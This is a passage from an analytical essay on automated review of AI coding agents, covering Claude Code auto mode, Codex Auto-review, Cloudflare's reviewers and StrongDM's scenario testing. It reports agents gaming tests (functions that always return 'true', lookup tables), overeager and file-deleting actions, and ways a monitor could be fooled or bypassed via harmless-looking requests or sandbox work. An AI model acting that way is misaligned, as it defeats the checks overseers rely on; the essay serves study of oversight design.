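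The missed problems rarely seemed to cause trouble, though. Claude traced 345 of them, and a later bug fix touched the same lines in 20 cases, compared with about 17 expected for other new code. The follow-up lasted six weeks at most and measured only bugs, so it could have missed slower problems such as code that is hard to change. Still, blocking every violation would probably have delayed many harmless changes. Claude also advised against enforcing 16 of the team's norms mechanically, because authors had challenged them, sometimes with good reason.

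### Where to set the reviewer's threshold

A reviewer that flags more changes usually catches more faults and raises more false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues' formula for the value of a review comment, which sets the cost saved against the costs of checking and of false alarms, helps to decide where to stop. Setting the value to zero gives the lowest precision at which a flag is worth raising:

break-even precision = (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

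In the example, checking a flag takes half an hour. Suppose a false alarm wastes another hour and catching a gamed change saves 20 hours. The break-even precision is then 1.5 / 21, or 7%, so even the reviewer whose flags are right 30% of the time would be worth using.

A company should apply the formula to the extra flags that a looser setting would produce, because the average across all flags can be misleading. Suppose a looser setting raises the false-alarm rate from 2% to 10% and the recall from 90% to 97.5%. The reviewer now catches 39 gamed changes instead of 36 but flags 68 more honest ones. Although 31% of all its flags are still right, only 4% of the extra flags are, which is below the break-even point.

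Deployed reviewers favour precision partly because most of their comments are about ordinary bugs and save far less than 20 hours. False alarms also make authors less likely to read later comments. A reviewer that finds 90% of faults helps authors fix at most 45% if they read only half its comments, so one that finds 70% is more useful if they read every comment.

A check should have a lower threshold for blocking when another check follows it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an example from its coding agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, a model decides in two stages whether the agent may run a command. A fast first stage blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders only what the first one blocked.

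| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but can't catch dangerous actions that the first stage missed. The first stage catches 93.4% of dangerous actions and the second confirms about 89% of those, so together they catch 83%. Anthropic measured the miss rates on only 52 real cases, so the true combined miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

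### What people catch when they see everything

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on the opposite arrangement, in which people approve every action. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

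The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so combining the two would have raised the share caught by about half a percentage point. Anthropic has an interest in this result, and people may take more care with their own projects than with a vendor's test environment. The experiment also doesn't show how well people judge a short list in which most of the flags are right. In Anthropic's usage data, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they pay more attention to some decisions than others.

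### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI uses a similar system for its Codex agent. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit files in its own folder but can't use the network. Previously, users had to approve each action outside the sandbox or give the agent full access. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a third option in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, in which a separate agent decides whether to approve these actions. They separate the roles because training pushes the main agent to finish its task, so it may treat the need for approval as just another obstacle.

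A snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI illustrates the system. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and Auto-review judged the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, which meant three interruptions instead of 720.

The snapshot doesn't show how many of the seven denials were correct. In a separate test on requests from real work that users had approved, Auto-review denied 0.9%. That is about the same as its denial rate in the snapshot, so most of the seven could have been false alarms.

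Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, such as by weakening security or making an irreversible change. Real cases may be harder to catch. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of data leaks in a synthetic set but 17% of real overeager actions, though the two sets also contain different kinds of action.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. They also don't expect it to stop a model that deliberately hides its aims, since such a model could make its request look harmless or do the damage inside the sandbox. Auto-review never examines actions inside the sandbox, which normally include writing the code, so an agent could write the lookup table from the database example without triggering a review.

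A user can also weaken the boundary by accident. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its staff who used Codex had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything an agent might do. On his blog, Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted users' files. The deletions happened most often in full access mode, with both the sandbox and Auto-review off.

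The reviewer is only partly separated from the agent's context. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's visible updates, commands and command outputs, but not its hidden reasoning. Anthropic also removes the agent's messages and command outputs from its classifier's input, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on overeager actions.

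### Cloudflare's specialist reviewers

Cloudflare reviews finished changes rather than single actions. Up to seven specialist agents read each change for problems in areas such as security, performance, code quality and documentation. A coordinator merges duplicate findings, discards doubtful ones and decides whether to approve the change. The agents' prompts also list what to ignore. For example, the security reviewer should not report theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Cloudflare considers these exclusions the most valuable part of its prompts.

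Between March 10 and April 9, 2026, the system ran 131,246 reviews on 48,095 changes. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds. Changes averaged 2.7 reviews and about $3.25 each. The lightest reviews cost $0.20 on average, the middle tier $0.67 and full reviews $1.68. If every review had cost $1.68, the total would have been about 40% higher. Using lighter reviews probably saved less than that, since a short change costs less to read even with every specialist involved.

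The reviewers made about 1.2 findings per review. Cloudflare says the security reviewer has the highest share of critical findings, but by its own counts the share is 4.0% for security and 8.6% for code quality. The totals probably include some problems several times, because each new review has to repeat any finding the author hasn't fixed.

Engineers can force an approval by commenting "break glass", and they did so 288 times, on 0.6% of changes. This low rate shows that the system rarely obstructs urgent work, but it is a poor measure of its accuracy. The rules favour approval, so most changes probably never needed an override, and engineers can also use the command when a model provider is down.

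Cloudflare does not consider the system a replacement for human review. The system's reviewers struggle to judge whether a change takes the software's design in the right direction. They can notice a change to an interface but can't confirm that every program using it has been updated, and they miss some bugs that depend on precise timing.

### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, went much further. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a three-person team whose rules forbid people to write or review code. People instead write specifications, choose test scenarios and watch the scores, according to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026).

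The team first relied on ordinary tests, but the agents took shortcuts such as writing a function that always returns "true". It then replaced many of the tests with scenarios, each of which describes something a user wants to do from start to finish. The team often stores these outside the codebase, and a model judges the results:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs through the scenarios

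The software has to work with services such as Slack, Jira and Okta, so the team had agents build imitations of them. Agents can run thousands of scenarios an hour on these imitations without reaching the real services' usage limits or damaging anything.

*How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) compares the hidden scenarios to testing by an outside quality team, which is expensive but very effective. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on model use has room for improvement. Willison puts this at $20,000 a month per engineer and thinks the method would be far less interesting at that price.

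The scenarios may also be less independent than a true held-out set. Willison reports that agents ran them constantly while building the software, so the agents could adapt to them over many rounds. The imitation services are another possible weakness. If an agent misreads Slack's documentation when it builds the copy, and another agent makes the same mistake in the product, the product will work with the copy but fail with the real Slack. The team reduces this risk by using the services' public client libraries as a standard for the copies. McCarthy gives no defect rates, so it is hard to tell how well all this works.

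### What stays shared

| | Separate from the author | Shared with the author | Outside the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Auto-review | Session, task and hidden reasoning | Developer, visible messages, reasons for each denial | Everything done inside the sandbox |
| Cloudflare | Sessions and tasks, with models from three developers | The author's description of the change, comments on earlier versions | Effects on other systems |
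| StrongDM | Scenarios, when the team stores them elsewhere | Results from repeated runs | The code itself |

Many companies probably separate writing code from reviewing it less than this. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. In the survey, 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and only 14% had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code.

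Cloudflare uses models from several developers, but its specialist reviewers aren't necessarily independent. They all read the same file of background information, so a misleading description of the change could affect every one of them. The author can also close a finding by replying "won't fix" without giving a reason.

The three systems would catch different faults in the database program. Auto-review would let the lookup table through but might stop the agent from fetching the expected answers from a private server. Cloudflare's code quality reviewer would probably notice the table in the source. StrongDM's scenarios would expose the table if they used a query that isn't in it. They would also expose the program whose features work only one at a time, if somebody had written a scenario that combines them. But if the agent left a password in the code, every scenario could still succeed,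 and only a reviewer who read the code would have much chance of finding it.
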